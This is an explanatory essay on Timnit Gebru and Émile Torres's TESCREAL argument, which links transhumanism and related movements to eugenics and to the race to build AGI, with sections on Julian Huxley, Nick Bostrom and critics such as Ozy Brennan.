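# The TESCREAL argument: Gebru and Torres on eugenics and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence

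## What Gebru and Torres argue

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian, coined it while writing a paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hoped-for AI system able to do most or all intellectual tasks. They treat the seven as one connected group, the TESCREAL bundle. They argue that the bundle descends from the British and American eugenics movement and supplies much of the motive and money behind today's attempts to build AGI. The online journal First Monday published the paper in April 2024, more than a year after Gebru began giving talks on it.

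### The authors and their acronym

Gebru became known for studying bias in AI systems. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested facial recognition products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ and found that they worked significantly better on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women (Macalintal, 2023, *Learning from Timnit Gebru*). Gebru later co-led Google's ethical AI team. Google forced her out in December 2020 (MIT Technology Review, 2020) after a long dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2021 she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

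For about a decade, Torres belonged to the community that studies existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Many people in that community now call themselves longtermists. Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* is the transcript of a 2023 public event at which Gebru asked Torres about breaking with the community. Torres had begun reading scholars who were not white men, and came to find the longtermists' picture of the future impoverished by comparison. Torres had also studied population ethics, which asks how to value lives that may or may not come to exist, and found the arguments for longtermism weaker than its influence on billionaires and the United Nations would suggest. Torres also pointed to the history of utopian movements that turned violent. On Torres's reading, many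 of them had combined a vision of paradise with broadly utilitarian reasoning, as longtermism does.

Gebru proposed the paper. She was interested in "the eugenics angle of the whole AGI movement", and effective altruists had annoyed her for years. More than a decade earlier, someone had told her about an effective altruism conference where the investor Peter Thiel called AI the number one thing to work on. She could ignore such people then because they were on the fringe of her field. By 2023 they were funding some of its largest companies, and she felt they were preventing her from doing her job.

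Each time Gebru and Torres mentioned an influential figure such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom in their draft, they had to list all the movements he was involved in, and their point got lost. Torres therefore proposed an acronym made from the movements' initials, in roughly the order in which the movements emerged, as Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* explains. Both say the work surprised them. Gebru had expected a subtle, indirect link to eugenics and came to think it was direct. Torres had not noticed, while an insider, how often racist, sexist and ableist attitudes occurred in the community.

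### From keynote to paper

In February 2023 Gebru gave a keynote, "Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through AGI", at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The fullest written account of a talk with that title is *Robots are Racist*, a hostile column Solana wrote that spring. Solana does not name the venue and mocks nearly everything Gebru said, but the order of Gebru's points is clear enough. She began with what people mean by AGI and concluded that it comes down to a very smart machine that can do anything for anyone in any environment. She thought this sounded unpredictable and could not see why anyone would build it. She then traced present-day utopian thinking back to nineteenth-century eugenics, and discussed the forced sterilisations in California. Next she discussed Bostrom and the idea that trillions of future simulated people might outweigh everyone now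 alive.

In the last part of the talk, Gebru explained why she considers AGI inherently unsafe. She contrasted Facebook's claims about translation with the work of Lesan, a small company she partners with that translates Ethiopian languages. She ended by pleading for people to stop trying to build AGI, rather than try to make it safe.

Gebru was already using the acronym months before Torres explained it in print. Solana, who spells out all seven names, reports that she placed Bostrom in the "TESCREAL Bundle". Listeners more sympathetic than Solana heard much the same argument at her other talks. The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023) covers one at Stanford on 15 February, in which she said that AGI has its roots in early eugenics and that both come with talk of utopia and apocalypse. Macalintal, a student who heard her speak to Middlebury College that April, noted that she covered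 competing definitions of AGI, then the history of eugenics, then the bundle and its funders.

Torres's article for Truthdig followed in June 2023. Torres went through the movements one at a time and used them to explain a dispute then in the news between "doomers", who expect AGI to kill everyone, and "accelerationists", who want it as soon as possible. Torres argued that the two camps want the same future and disagree mainly about the odds of disaster. The joint event came later that year. The paper appeared on 14 April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of First Monday edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. Gebru and Torres have continued to make the argument since. The research institute Data & Society hosted them for a discussion with Anita Say Chan, whose book *Predatory Data* came out in 2025, about a eugenics revival in big technology companies.

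### Two waves of eugenics

Everything in the argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of eugenics.

The English scientist Francis Galton started first-wave eugenics. He argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that ability is inherited and that "judicious marriages" over several generations could produce a highly gifted race, and he coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. "Positive" eugenics encouraged people with supposedly good traits to have more children, and "negative" eugenics stopped people whom eugenicists judged unfit from having any. California ran a forced sterilisation programme from 1909 to 1979.

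Gebru and Torres use "second-wave eugenics" to mean efforts to improve human traits by technology. Genetic engineering made the idea conceivable in the 1970s, and it took shape around 1990. Breeding needs many generations to change a population, whereas editing genes or adding machine parts to the body could in principle change people within one generation. Defenders generally hold that individuals and parents should make these choices, not the state, a position called liberal eugenics. Torres expects that in practice such a programme would end up restricting freedom.

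### The seven movements

Most of the dates below are in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated guide that follows the paper section by section.

- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits of body, mind and lifespan, and eventually become "posthuman". Gebru and Torres take the word from a 1957 text by the British biologist Julian Huxley. The modern movement dates from the late 1980s.
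- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement. Max More and Tom Morrow founded its Extropy Institute in 1988. "Extropy" is the imagined opposite of entropy, and Extropians wanted intelligence and order to grow without limit, with free markets rather than governments in charge.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that superhuman AI will bring a sudden break in history, the Singularity, and that people should act to make it go well. In the most influential version, an AI improves itself over and over until it towers above human intelligence. An Extropian, Mark Plus, coined "singularitarian" in 1991, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide public in 2005 with a book that predicted the Singularity for 2045.
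- Cosmism has Russian roots in the late nineteenth century, but Gebru and Torres mean the modern form that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). Humans merge with machines, upload their minds and spread through the universe, which they then re-engineer.
- Rationalism, in this sense, has nothing to do with Descartes. It is the community around LessWrong, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to improve human reasoning through probability theory and the study of bias. Many of its members decided that AI was the most important thing to reason about.
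- Effective altruism uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good. It took organised form in Oxford in 2011 around the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, with global poverty as its first concern. One of its best-known ideas is "earning to give": taking a highly paid job in order to donate the money.
- Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, and its name dates from 2017. It is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority; the strong form, which Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defended in 2019, makes it the overriding one.

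Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top. Longtermists reason from the number of people who could exist in the future. On one of Bostrom's estimates, the reachable universe could hold 10⁵⁸ future people, most of them digital minds living in computer simulations. About 1.3 billion people live in severe poverty today. If the goal is to help as many people as possible, and future people count equally, then even a minute change in the odds of that future outweighs anything one could do for the poor. Longtermists give AI so much attention because an AGI that goes well might bring those future people into existence, while one that goes badly would rule them out.

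### The argument, step by step

In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, Gebru and Torres write that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard methods, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. To explain why so many people in the field still treat building AGI as an obvious goal, they look to the beliefs of the people leading the effort rather than to misguided optimism. Their argument has five steps.

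1. Transhumanism came from eugenicists. The main exhibit is Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres reconstructs the thought like this: if selective breeding can produce the best possible human beings, why stop there, and not go on to a superior species? Modern transhumanists kept that aim and took up the newer technological methods. On this account transhumanism is a descendant of first-wave eugenics and also an instance of the second wave.

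2. The other six movements grew out of transhumanism or share its people. Torres regards Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations on it. Yudkowsky had been active among the Extropians before he founded LessWrong, effective altruists borrowed the Rationalists' tools, and longtermism then arose among effective altruists. Torres compares the result to suburban sprawl, with towns running into each other and no clear borders between them. Gebru was a little more careful at the Truthdig event. The last four letters, she said, need not involve transhumanism, and what she found running through all seven was the utilitarian urge to maximise something.

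3. Eugenic attitudes persist in these movements. Part of the evidence is what people have said and done. Several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, whose work on race and intelligence the authors consider racist. A former effective altruist, Carla Cremer, reported that leaders of that movement had tried out a scoring system for members which took points away for an IQ below 120. Gebru also has an argument that needs no such examples. To call some people "enhanced", she told her Stanford audience, one must first decide what a better human is like, and that already ranks people as the first eugenicists did.

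4. These movements motivate and fund the pursuit of AGI. People who expect AGI to bring paradise have a reason to build it, and people who fear the wrong AGI have a reason to build a safe one first. Wealthy backers with ties to the bundle put early money into DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Torres does not leave out ordinary commerce: Microsoft and Google "are of course driven by the profit motive", the Truthdig article concedes, but Torres holds that the ideas matter no less.

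5. The result is unscoped systems, which harm marginalised groups while talk of safety deflects accountability. "Unscoped" is the authors' word for a system with no defined set of uses. Their examples of harm are mostly about how companies make such systems. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. LAION-5B, a collection of some five billion images for training image generators, turned out to contain child sexual abuse material. Lesan's chief technology officer said that investors had walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the big models do poorly in the languages it serves. Large models also use a great deal of energy, and the authors argue that the environmental costs fall hardest on communities that gain least from them.

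The charge about safety in that last step is aimed at companies that call themselves "AI safety" organisations, not at the testing of AI products. These companies use the name because they worry about a future catastrophe, but in the authors' view they meanwhile release unsafe products and gather power. Gebru and Torres argue that language that makes a program sound like a thinking being has a similar effect, because it draws attention away from the company that built it.

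### What unites the bundle

Gebru and Torres group seven movements under one name because the movements share four properties, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Two of these properties, a common history with overlapping membership and the persistence of discriminatory attitudes, are part of the steps above.

Another is eschatology, the theology of the end of the world and humanity's fate. The movements promise an end to suffering, ageing and death, and many of their members also warn of extinction. Gebru and Torres call these two sides of the same coin, since both give AGI godlike power and often come from the same people. Gebru's favourite example is Elon Musk. He helped to found OpenAI in 2015 after Google had bought DeepMind. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI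 systems, then announced his own AI company within months. Gebru disagrees with critics who call this inconsistent. She thinks Musk consistently warns of apocalypse whenever someone else controls the leading company.

The bundle's remaining property is its influence, along with its tendency to produce new variants. Jaiswal names Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Marc Andreessen among the rich and powerful people whom Gebru and Torres connect with the bundle or its vision of the future. The most prominent variant is effective accelerationism, a movement for building AI as fast as possible. It appeared too late to be included in the acronym, though Gebru and Torres joked at the joint event about making the acronym even clunkier to fit it in.

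Gebru and Torres take their evidence from the writings of leading figures in the movement to build AGI, investigative reporting about projects and the money that connects organisations, and scholarly histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Their claim concerns the ideas that drive the race to build AGI. They do not survey people who work on AI or claim to know what most of them believe. They write that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews", and they accept that some researchers may not realise how close they are to them.

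Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers give up on a machine for every purpose and build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" that put people's safety first. Engineers can specify what a program should do if it detects one crop disease or translates one particular language, and then test whether it does it. At the Truthdig event, someone asked Gebru what policies to support instead of a pause on AI research. She said to start with the workers whom AI companies exploit or displace and the data that those companies take without permission.

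## Julian Huxley and the descent of transhumanism from eugenics

Julian Huxley (1887–1975) was a British evolutionary biologist, the first director of UNESCO and the elder brother of the novelist Aldous Huxley. Gebru and Torres's claim that transhumanism came from eugenicists depends mostly on him. His support for eugenics is easy to document, but it is much harder to tell whether the movement that now uses his word also got its aims from him, and its founders deny that it did.

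### Getting the dates right

Huxley developed transhumanism before he became president of the British Eugenics Society, not during his presidency, as some summaries say. According to Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, he became a fellow of the society in 1925, joined its council in 1931, and served as vice-president from 1937 to 1944 and as president from 1959 to 1962. He sketched out transhumanism as a "new religion" for the future in February 1951 and used the sketch in a lecture that year. His essay "Transhumanism" followed in 1957. The correction does little to distance him from eugenics, though, since by 1951 he had belonged to the society for about 25 years.

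The word "transhumanism" appears in Julian Huxley's *Religion Without Revelation* only in the revised edition of 1957, which reprints the 1951 lecture, according to Dard and Moatti (2016) in *Aux origines du mot 'transhumanisme'*. Several writers, including Bostrom (2005) in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, wrongly trace it to the original 1927 edition. The French engineer Jean Coutrot, a friend of Aldous Huxley, had already spoken of "transhumanisme" at a conference in May 1939. Coutrot may have passed the word to the Huxleys or got it from them, and Dard and Moatti doubt that anyone will be able to establish which.

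In his 1927 book, Huxley argued that science could give humanity a shared vision of its future, based on its evolutionary past. In February of that year, he and four other biologists and physicians wrote to the members of the Genetical Society, Britain's professional body for geneticists, asking them to support the Eugenics Society. According to Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026) in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, the support was for a campaign for a bill to legalise the sterilisation of people the Eugenics Society considered "mentally unfit". Parliament defeated the bill in 1931.

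### What Huxley meant by improvement

Huxley wanted the population to include more able people, but he rejected the Nazi idea that race showed who they were. In *We Europeans* (1935), which he wrote with the anthropologist A. C. Haddon, he attacked the notion of an Aryan race as a political idea presented as biology. Bernhardt-Radu says in *The eugenicist of UNESCO* that genetics and statistics had convinced Huxley that people differ more within racial groups than between them.

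His views on class are harder to summarise. In a 1936 lecture to the Eugenics Society he argued that the British social system stunted most people's growth and wasted a great deal of innate ability. He wanted to raise everyone's standard of diet and education, partly for a eugenic reason. Once everybody lived in equally good conditions, the remaining differences would show who was better endowed. In 1941 he worked out what eugenic policy would look like if one took the existing class system for granted, and wrote that the poorest should not have too easy access to relief or hospital treatment, and that long unemployment should be a ground for sterilisation. Quoting this much harsher passage without that condition is unfair to him, because his own proposal was to equalise the environment. He still supported eugenics, though, and was objecting to its class bias.

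Huxley stated his hopes most clearly in the pamphlet he wrote for UNESCO in 1946. He wanted clinics that would offer birth control and genetic counselling, and he wanted people to learn about artificial insemination and frozen sperm and eggs. He also hoped to raise average intelligence by having more children born to intelligent parents. According to Bernhardt-Radu, Huxley reasoned that if the average IQ rose from 100 to 120, there would be many more people at the level of "genius", around 160. On a bell curve with the usual standard deviation of 15, about 1 person in 32,000 scores above 160 when the average is 100, and about 1 in 260 when it is 120. UNESCO's Preparatory Commission rejected the pamphlet and labelled it the director's personal view.

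Huxley's essay *Transhumanism* contains little biology, which may surprise readers who come to it from that pamphlet. Huxley compares humanity to someone suddenly appointed managing director of "the business of evolution", then calls for better education, less ugly towns and techniques of "spiritual development". He defines transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", and he never mentions eugenics. The closest he comes is saying that "quality of people, not mere quantity" should be the aim. Eugenicists had talked about the "quality" of the population for decades, so the phrase may echo them, but Huxley uses it to argue for slowing population growth.

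Dunér, who studied Huxley's papers, shows that he continued to argue for eugenics into the 1960s, including insemination by selected donors, and that he was also interested in newer methods. In 1962 he recommended research on psychedelic drugs as a possible means of human enhancement. Dunér therefore disagrees that his transhumanism was a programme of social reform, though the essay could be read that way.

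### From Huxley to the Extropians

Gebru and Torres argue that Max More and the other Extropians of the late 1980s inherited Huxley's aim but replaced his method, selective breeding, with newer technology. The historian Paul Weindling, whom Dunér cites, has also suggested treating Huxley as a link between the older eugenics and one based on molecular biology.

Transhumanists give the movement a different origin. Bostrom places its roots in "rational humanism", the tradition of Isaac Newton, John Locke, Immanuel Kant and others who relied on science and reason instead of revelation. Max More once proposed a new calendar that would begin in 1620, when Francis Bacon published his *Novum Organum*. He says that he coined "transhumanism" in its modern sense in 1990, and that Huxley never developed his view into a philosophical position. Natasha Vita-More, another founder of the movement, calls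 the link to Huxley a "misconception". The historian Elise Bohan calls it an error, but Dunér notes that she relies on statements by More and Vita-More.

More has also written that Huxley's use of the term came to light only "years after" his own. The movement's magazine, *Extropy*, makes that difficult to accept as it stands:

- In 1989 More favourably reviewed *Are You a Transhuman?* by the futurist FM-2030 (born Fereidoun Esfandiary). FM-2030's teaching files show that he had used D. S. Halacy's *Cyborg* (1965), which takes the idea of the transhuman from Huxley by name.
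- In 1990 More published a list of books that he thought embodied Extropian ideas. One of them, Albert Rosenfeld's *Prolongevity II*, looks forward to a civilisation of "Sir Julian Huxley's 'trans-humans'".
- In 1991, in issue 7, More printed a glossary that credits "transhuman" to Huxley and "transhumanism" to More himself. The credits are nearly the wrong way round, since "transhumanism" was the word Huxley had used as a name for his belief.
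- In 1993, in issue 10, a new glossary defined a transhuman as someone becoming "biologically, neurologically, and genetically posthuman". Huxley's name had gone.

So More knew by 1991 that Huxley had some connection with the vocabulary. Dunér offers two explanations for why More did not credit him: the new definition may have brought Huxley uncomfortably close to eugenics, or More may not have realised how concretely Huxley had thought about biological enhancement. She sees real continuity between the two men, even in small details. For example, Huxley called the evolution of mind "anti-entropic", and More built his philosophy on "extropy". But she allows that More may have invented transhumanism afresh. None of these documents shows More taking eugenic ideas from Huxley, and a glossary entry is weak evidence that a whole philosophy descended from him.

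The Enlightenment history is incomplete too. Enlightenment thinkers mostly hoped to improve society by reorganising it. Dunér argues that transhumanists also needed the idea that humanity is an unfinished species which can direct its own evolution, and that this idea makes sense only after Darwin. Huxley was one of the idea's best-known advocates, so he is hard to leave out of the history, even for someone who thinks Gebru and Torres exaggerate his influence.

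### Two meanings of "eugenics"

The dispute is partly about what "eugenics" means. The word can refer narrowly to controlling who may have children, or broadly to any effort to improve human traits. Gebru and Torres openly use the broad sense when they speak of a second wave, but in ordinary cases, whether something counts as eugenics depends on which sense is used.

A couple may each carry one copy of the gene variant that causes Tay-Sachs disease, which usually kills in early childhood. A child who inherits two copies has the disease. Each embryo has a 1 in 4 chance of inheriting two copies, a 1 in 2 chance of inheriting one and a 1 in 4 chance of inheriting none. If the couple use IVF, a clinic can test the embryos, and the couple can choose one that will not develop the disease.

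This is not eugenics in the narrow sense. Nobody is telling the couple whether they may have children, and the test may let them have a child they would otherwise not have risked. The test also would not achieve what Galton wanted, because two-thirds of the healthy embryos still carry the variant, while children with the disease would have died before they could pass it on. It is probably eugenics in the broad sense, if preventing a disease counts as improving a trait. Bernhardt-Radu counts embryo selection among the surviving parts of Huxley's programme.

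The argument needs different senses at different points:

- For the claim that transhumanism came from eugenicists, the narrow sense is the one that makes the ancestry damaging. Huxley largely fits it, since he helped the Eugenics Society during its sterilisation campaign and wanted less "endowed" people to have fewer children.
- For the claim that transhumanism is itself a form of eugenics, only the broad sense will do. An adult who wants to edit their own genes controls nobody's reproduction. But in this sense the Tay-Sachs couple are practising eugenics too, so the word alone no longer tells us that anyone has done something wrong.
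- For the claim that eugenic attitudes persist in the later movements, neither sense is enough. It takes evidence that people in them regard some human beings as worth less than others. Gebru thinks that any idea of an "enhanced" human already involves such a ranking. The couple are a hard case for her, because one can want a child to be spared a disease without thinking less of children who have it. Some disability advocates would dispute that.

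The claims about who funds AGI and whom it harms can be made without the word "eugenics". A reader who has just learned about forced sterilisation in California may feel the same horror at everything else called by that name.

### Is liberal eugenics liberal?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar defends a form of eugenics, under that name, in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004). Parents already choose schools, diets and music lessons to give their children certain abilities, and liberal states let them act on their own idea of a good life. If parents may produce a trait by changing a child's environment, Agar argues, they may in principle produce it by changing the child's genes. He thinks the state should stay neutral about which traits are best, but that parents must not narrow the range of lives the child could go on to choose. On this view, the old eugenics was wrong chiefly because governments imposed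 one ideal on everybody.

Many transhumanists say something similar. Simon Young, whom Dunér quotes, rejects any "tyrannical eugenic breeding program" and says transhumanists want people to be free to improve their own lives and their children's. Max More saw the problem of coercion early on. *Extropy* advertised a tape of a lecture in which he asked how humankind could change its nature "without the oppression of central control".

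Torres replies that a programme that is liberal in principle would still end up restricting freedom in practice. This could happen without any new law. If most parents in a city paid for genes that improved memory, those who refused would put their own children at a disadvantage, and schools and employers might come to expect the improved level.

This worry has some historical support, because the old eugenics was not always coercive, and voluntary measures could still reflect the planner's preferences. Aylward and colleagues mention tax rebates meant to make children more affordable for the middle and professional classes. Huxley also had a clear idea of who should take the advice his clinics would have offered.

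Embryo testing for serious disease has existed since about 1990, and neither British nor American law requires parents to use it. This is some evidence, contrary to Torres, that such choices can remain voluntary. It is weaker evidence about enhancement, where parents would be competing for advantage instead of avoiding an illness. Torres could well be right about enhancement, but so far that claim is a prediction.

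### Does the origin matter?

Even if Huxley did hand transhumanism on to More, its origin does not settle whether it is a good idea. Philosophers call the mistake of thinking otherwise the genetic fallacy, where "genetic" refers to origin and not to genes. Huxley also helped to create modern evolutionary theory, UNESCO and the World Wildlife Fund, and few people think worse of them because he supported eugenics. R. A. Fisher, who signed the 1927 letter with him and supported eugenics throughout his career, devised statistical methods that researchers still use in medical trials.

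This objection would be decisive if Gebru and Torres had argued only from ancestry, but they also claim that the aims and attitudes of eugenics persisted. Torres edited a series for Truthdig called "Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century: New Names, Old Ideas", which fairly summarizes their position. If the ideas are the same, whatever was wrong with them in 1927 is still wrong now, and the history is useful because it shows where such ideas have led.

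The evidence from Huxley on aims is mixed. He and More both wanted humans to take charge of their own evolution. But Huxley wanted the species to transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity", guided by experts, while More wanted individuals to transcend themselves and distrusted anyone who offered to plan this for them. The aim therefore changed as well as the technology. This change also removes the part of Huxley's programme that most people now object to, unless Torres is right that the pressure would return by other means.

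Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in English, was a committed eugenicist before and after he did so, and he saw both eugenics and transhumanism as ways to steer human evolution. He died in 1975, thirteen years before the first issue of *Extropy*. His case does not support either side in the dispute over whether later transhumanists think of some human beings as inferior, which has to be judged by what they themselves have said and done.

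## Nick Bostrom and the links among the seven movements

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher born in 1973, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until the university closed it in 2024. Torres points to his presence in nearly all seven movements to show why they need one name. Bostrom also wrote two of the texts that critics quote most often as evidence of eugenic thinking among later transhumanists, an email from 1996 and a passage in a 2002 paper. His career is good evidence that the movements' leaders overlap, but much weaker evidence about their ordinary members.

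### Bostrom's links to each movement

Bostrom has direct ties to five of the seven movements. His links to singularitarianism and cosmism rest mostly on similar ideas.

- Transhumanism: Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. He has published several papers defending human enhancement, and Truthdig lists him as a customer of Alcor, a company that freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them.
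- Extropianism: he posted occasionally on the Extropians' mailing list for a few years while he was a student in London, as Bostrom recalls in *Apology for an Old Email* (2023).
- Singularitarianism: his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea of a rapidly self-improving AI to a wide public. He avoided the word "singularity" in it, though, because he thought it had picked up too many utopian associations. Torres's main example of this movement is Kurzweil.
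- Cosmism: in 2003 Bostrom described a future in which vast numbers of digital people live on computers spread through space. This resembles Goertzel's cosmism, but Goertzel's manifesto came out seven years later, so Bostrom did not get the idea from it.
- Rationalism: the Future of Humanity Institute sponsored *Overcoming Bias*, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before he founded LessWrong.
- Effective altruism: the institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Toby Ord worked there. Bostrom has also given money to charities that effective altruists favour, such as GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households.
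- Longtermism: Torres counts one of Bostrom's papers among the founding documents of longtermism. Elon Musk shared it in 2022 with the comment "Likely the most important paper ever written".

Torres chose Bostrom because he has so many links to the movements, so he cannot be treated as a typical member. His links are therefore little evidence of how far the movements' memberships overlap in general.

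### Who counts as a TESCREAList?

Who counts as a TESCREAList depends on the definition, and Torres's 2023 article gives two. It first defines a TESCREAList as "someone who endorses most or all of this bundle". Later it applies the word to "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies", with Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Musk, Altman and the convicted cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried as examples. The 2024 paper reportedly uses the word even more loosely, for people who appear to endorse any of the seven ideologies.

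A woman may call herself an effective altruist, give a tenth of her salary to buy malaria nets, and have no opinion about AI or the far future.

| Definition | Bostrom | The malaria donor |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses most or all of the bundle | Yes | No |
| Has links to more than one movement | Yes | Depends on what a "link" is |
| Endorses any of the seven | Yes | Yes |

The middle case is difficult because "linked" is so vague. The donor probably chose her charity on the advice of GiveWell, which researches where donations do the most good. One of GiveWell's founders, Holden Karnofsky, later ran Open Philanthropy, which has funded both malaria nets and research on AI risk. The donor is a TESCREAList if using the same institutions counts as a link, but not if she has to hold the beliefs.

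The narrow and broad definitions support different claims. Most people who fit the narrow one probably hope for a posthuman future among the stars, since that is roughly what endorsing the bundle means, but the donor does not. It is therefore a mistake, even if an unintentional one, to show something about TESCREALists in the narrow sense and then apply it to everyone who fits the broad one.

Torres says that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views, but that the most influential figures often do. This is a reasonable reply if the argument is about who has power, but it does not help to decide whom the label fits.

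### Do the seven belong together?

Torres's comparison of the bundle to suburban sprawl is apt, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Torres needs. Each town in the sprawl touches the next, but people at one end may have little to do with people at the other. Similarly, Extropians may overlap with Rationalists, and Rationalists with effective altruists, although few effective altruists have anything in common with Extropians.

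Effective altruism is the hardest of the seven movements to link to the others. Torres suggests seeing it as the result of Rationalists turning to ethics. But it also has a separate source in the work of the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that failing to give to famine relief is like letting a child drown in a shallow pond to keep one's clothes clean. Ord drew on Singer when, in 2009, he founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income. Even the philosopher Alice Crary (2024), a severe critic of effective altruism who cites Torres with approval, says that the movement began with a focus on extreme poverty and animal suffering and later lost that focus.

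Gebru's suggestion that the later movements share an urge to maximise, and not necessarily transhumanism, fits this history better than Torres's account does. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott give her some support in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*. They compare three areas of effective altruism and argue that ranking, measurement and claims to technical expertise are central to how its members think about giving. But a habit of measuring, which many economists and health officials also have, is a much weaker bond than a shared hope of becoming posthuman.

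Singer's influence still leaves effective altruism open to some criticism. He has long argued that parents should sometimes be allowed to end the life of a severely disabled newborn, and disability activists have protested against him for decades. If effective altruists do undervalue disabled people, they could have learned to do so from Singer rather than from Julian Huxley.

#### Brennan: shared premises, different beliefs

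The most careful criticism of the label is *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024), by the Rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that the label refers to something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares the two men to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice how much the two parties agree on, such as elections and equality before the law, and would need a name for those shared beliefs.

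Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or wanting to settle space. Brennan also sees nothing sinister in calling the bundle a religion for atheists, who have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933.

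Much of the essay is about whether the bundle is dangerous. Torres quotes startling thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's claim that it is better to torture one person for fifty years than to let an enormous number of people each get a speck in the eye. Brennan replies that moral philosophers routinely invent such cases to find out where our principles and intuitions conflict. Brennan admits that effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their conclusions, and that this can be dangerous. But most of them stop well before the extreme conclusions, which they call "getting off the crazy train", and they find it hard to say why they stopped where they did. Brennan finds that in practice they have mostly raised funds, advised governments and courted journalists, as every social movement does.

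Brennan is less convincing on climate change. He says that Torres and the longtermists disagree only about the factual question of how likely AI and climate change are to cause extinction, and that philosophy has little to do with it. But Brennan has just argued that a one in a thousand chance of extinction from climate change should matter much more to a longtermist than to anyone else. If so, philosophy does affect their priorities.

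Brennan also accuses Torres of having a utopia of their own, only a vaguer one. Torres has called for an end to economic growth and for slowing or halting technological innovation, but Brennan points out that premature babies and people who need ventilators depend on technology to stay alive. These may be fair objections to Torres's politics, but Torres could be wrong about economic growth and still be right about how the seven movements are related.

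In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Brennan now stresses the differences, calling it dishonest to group Andreessen with the Rationalists. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while the Rationalists think it could kill everyone or make people immortal. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier essay, which said both sides expected a very strange future very soon. Brennan still grants that they have some common ground, jokingly comparing their hostility to that between different kinds of Lutherans.

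Torres similarly calls the quarrel a family dispute. Torres and Brennan disagree more sharply about whether people like Yudkowsky favour human extinction. Torres thinks that even the best outcome of the race to AGI would sideline and eliminate our species. Brennan replies that Yudkowsky is "one of the most profoundly anti-death people" they have ever met. Their disagreement partly reflects an old puzzle about personal identity. If a computer runs a perfect copy of someone's memories and personality, Brennan would say the person has survived, while Torres would say a human being is gone.

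#### Hughes and Sennesh: a conspiracy theory?

James Hughes, a transhumanist and socialist sociologist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher now at Vanderbilt University, attacked the label from the left in June 2023. Their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" says that Gebru and Torres link very different philosophies, some with incompatible principles, to portray a sinister network of companies, universities and charities. Hughes and Sennesh share some of the criticisms of these philosophies and of the billionaires who like them. But they argue that each philosophy also has a progressive wing, which Gebru and Torres ignore, and that condemning all of them discourages the left from thinking about the future at all.

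They discussed the subject again on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), a podcast episode about what is wrong with the acronym, the limits of "bourgeois futurism", and what an alternative would look like.

The argument is not a conspiracy theory, because Torres relies on published books, public donations and open memberships, not on claims of secret coordination. Torres does sometimes write as if there were a plot, as in the 2023 article's claim that these ideologies have "infiltrated the highest echelons of power". The objection that the movements have progressive wings is stronger. Hughes counts as a TESCREAList on the loosest definition, yet he opposes the concentration of wealth and power that Gebru and Torres object to. Transhumanism therefore does not commit anyone to the politics of Silicon Valley. Gebru and Torres can still reply that Hughes's wing is not the one funding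 AGI.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the argument is "highly polemical" and leaves out many other strands of AI's history. He also blames the lack of serious discussion on Gebru and Torres's habit of attacking critics on social media. Torres answers that the term is still fairly new, that more people are using it, and that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". This reply does not address Lazar's point about history. To do so, it would need to account for the AI researchers who pursued general intelligence without holding any of these beliefs.

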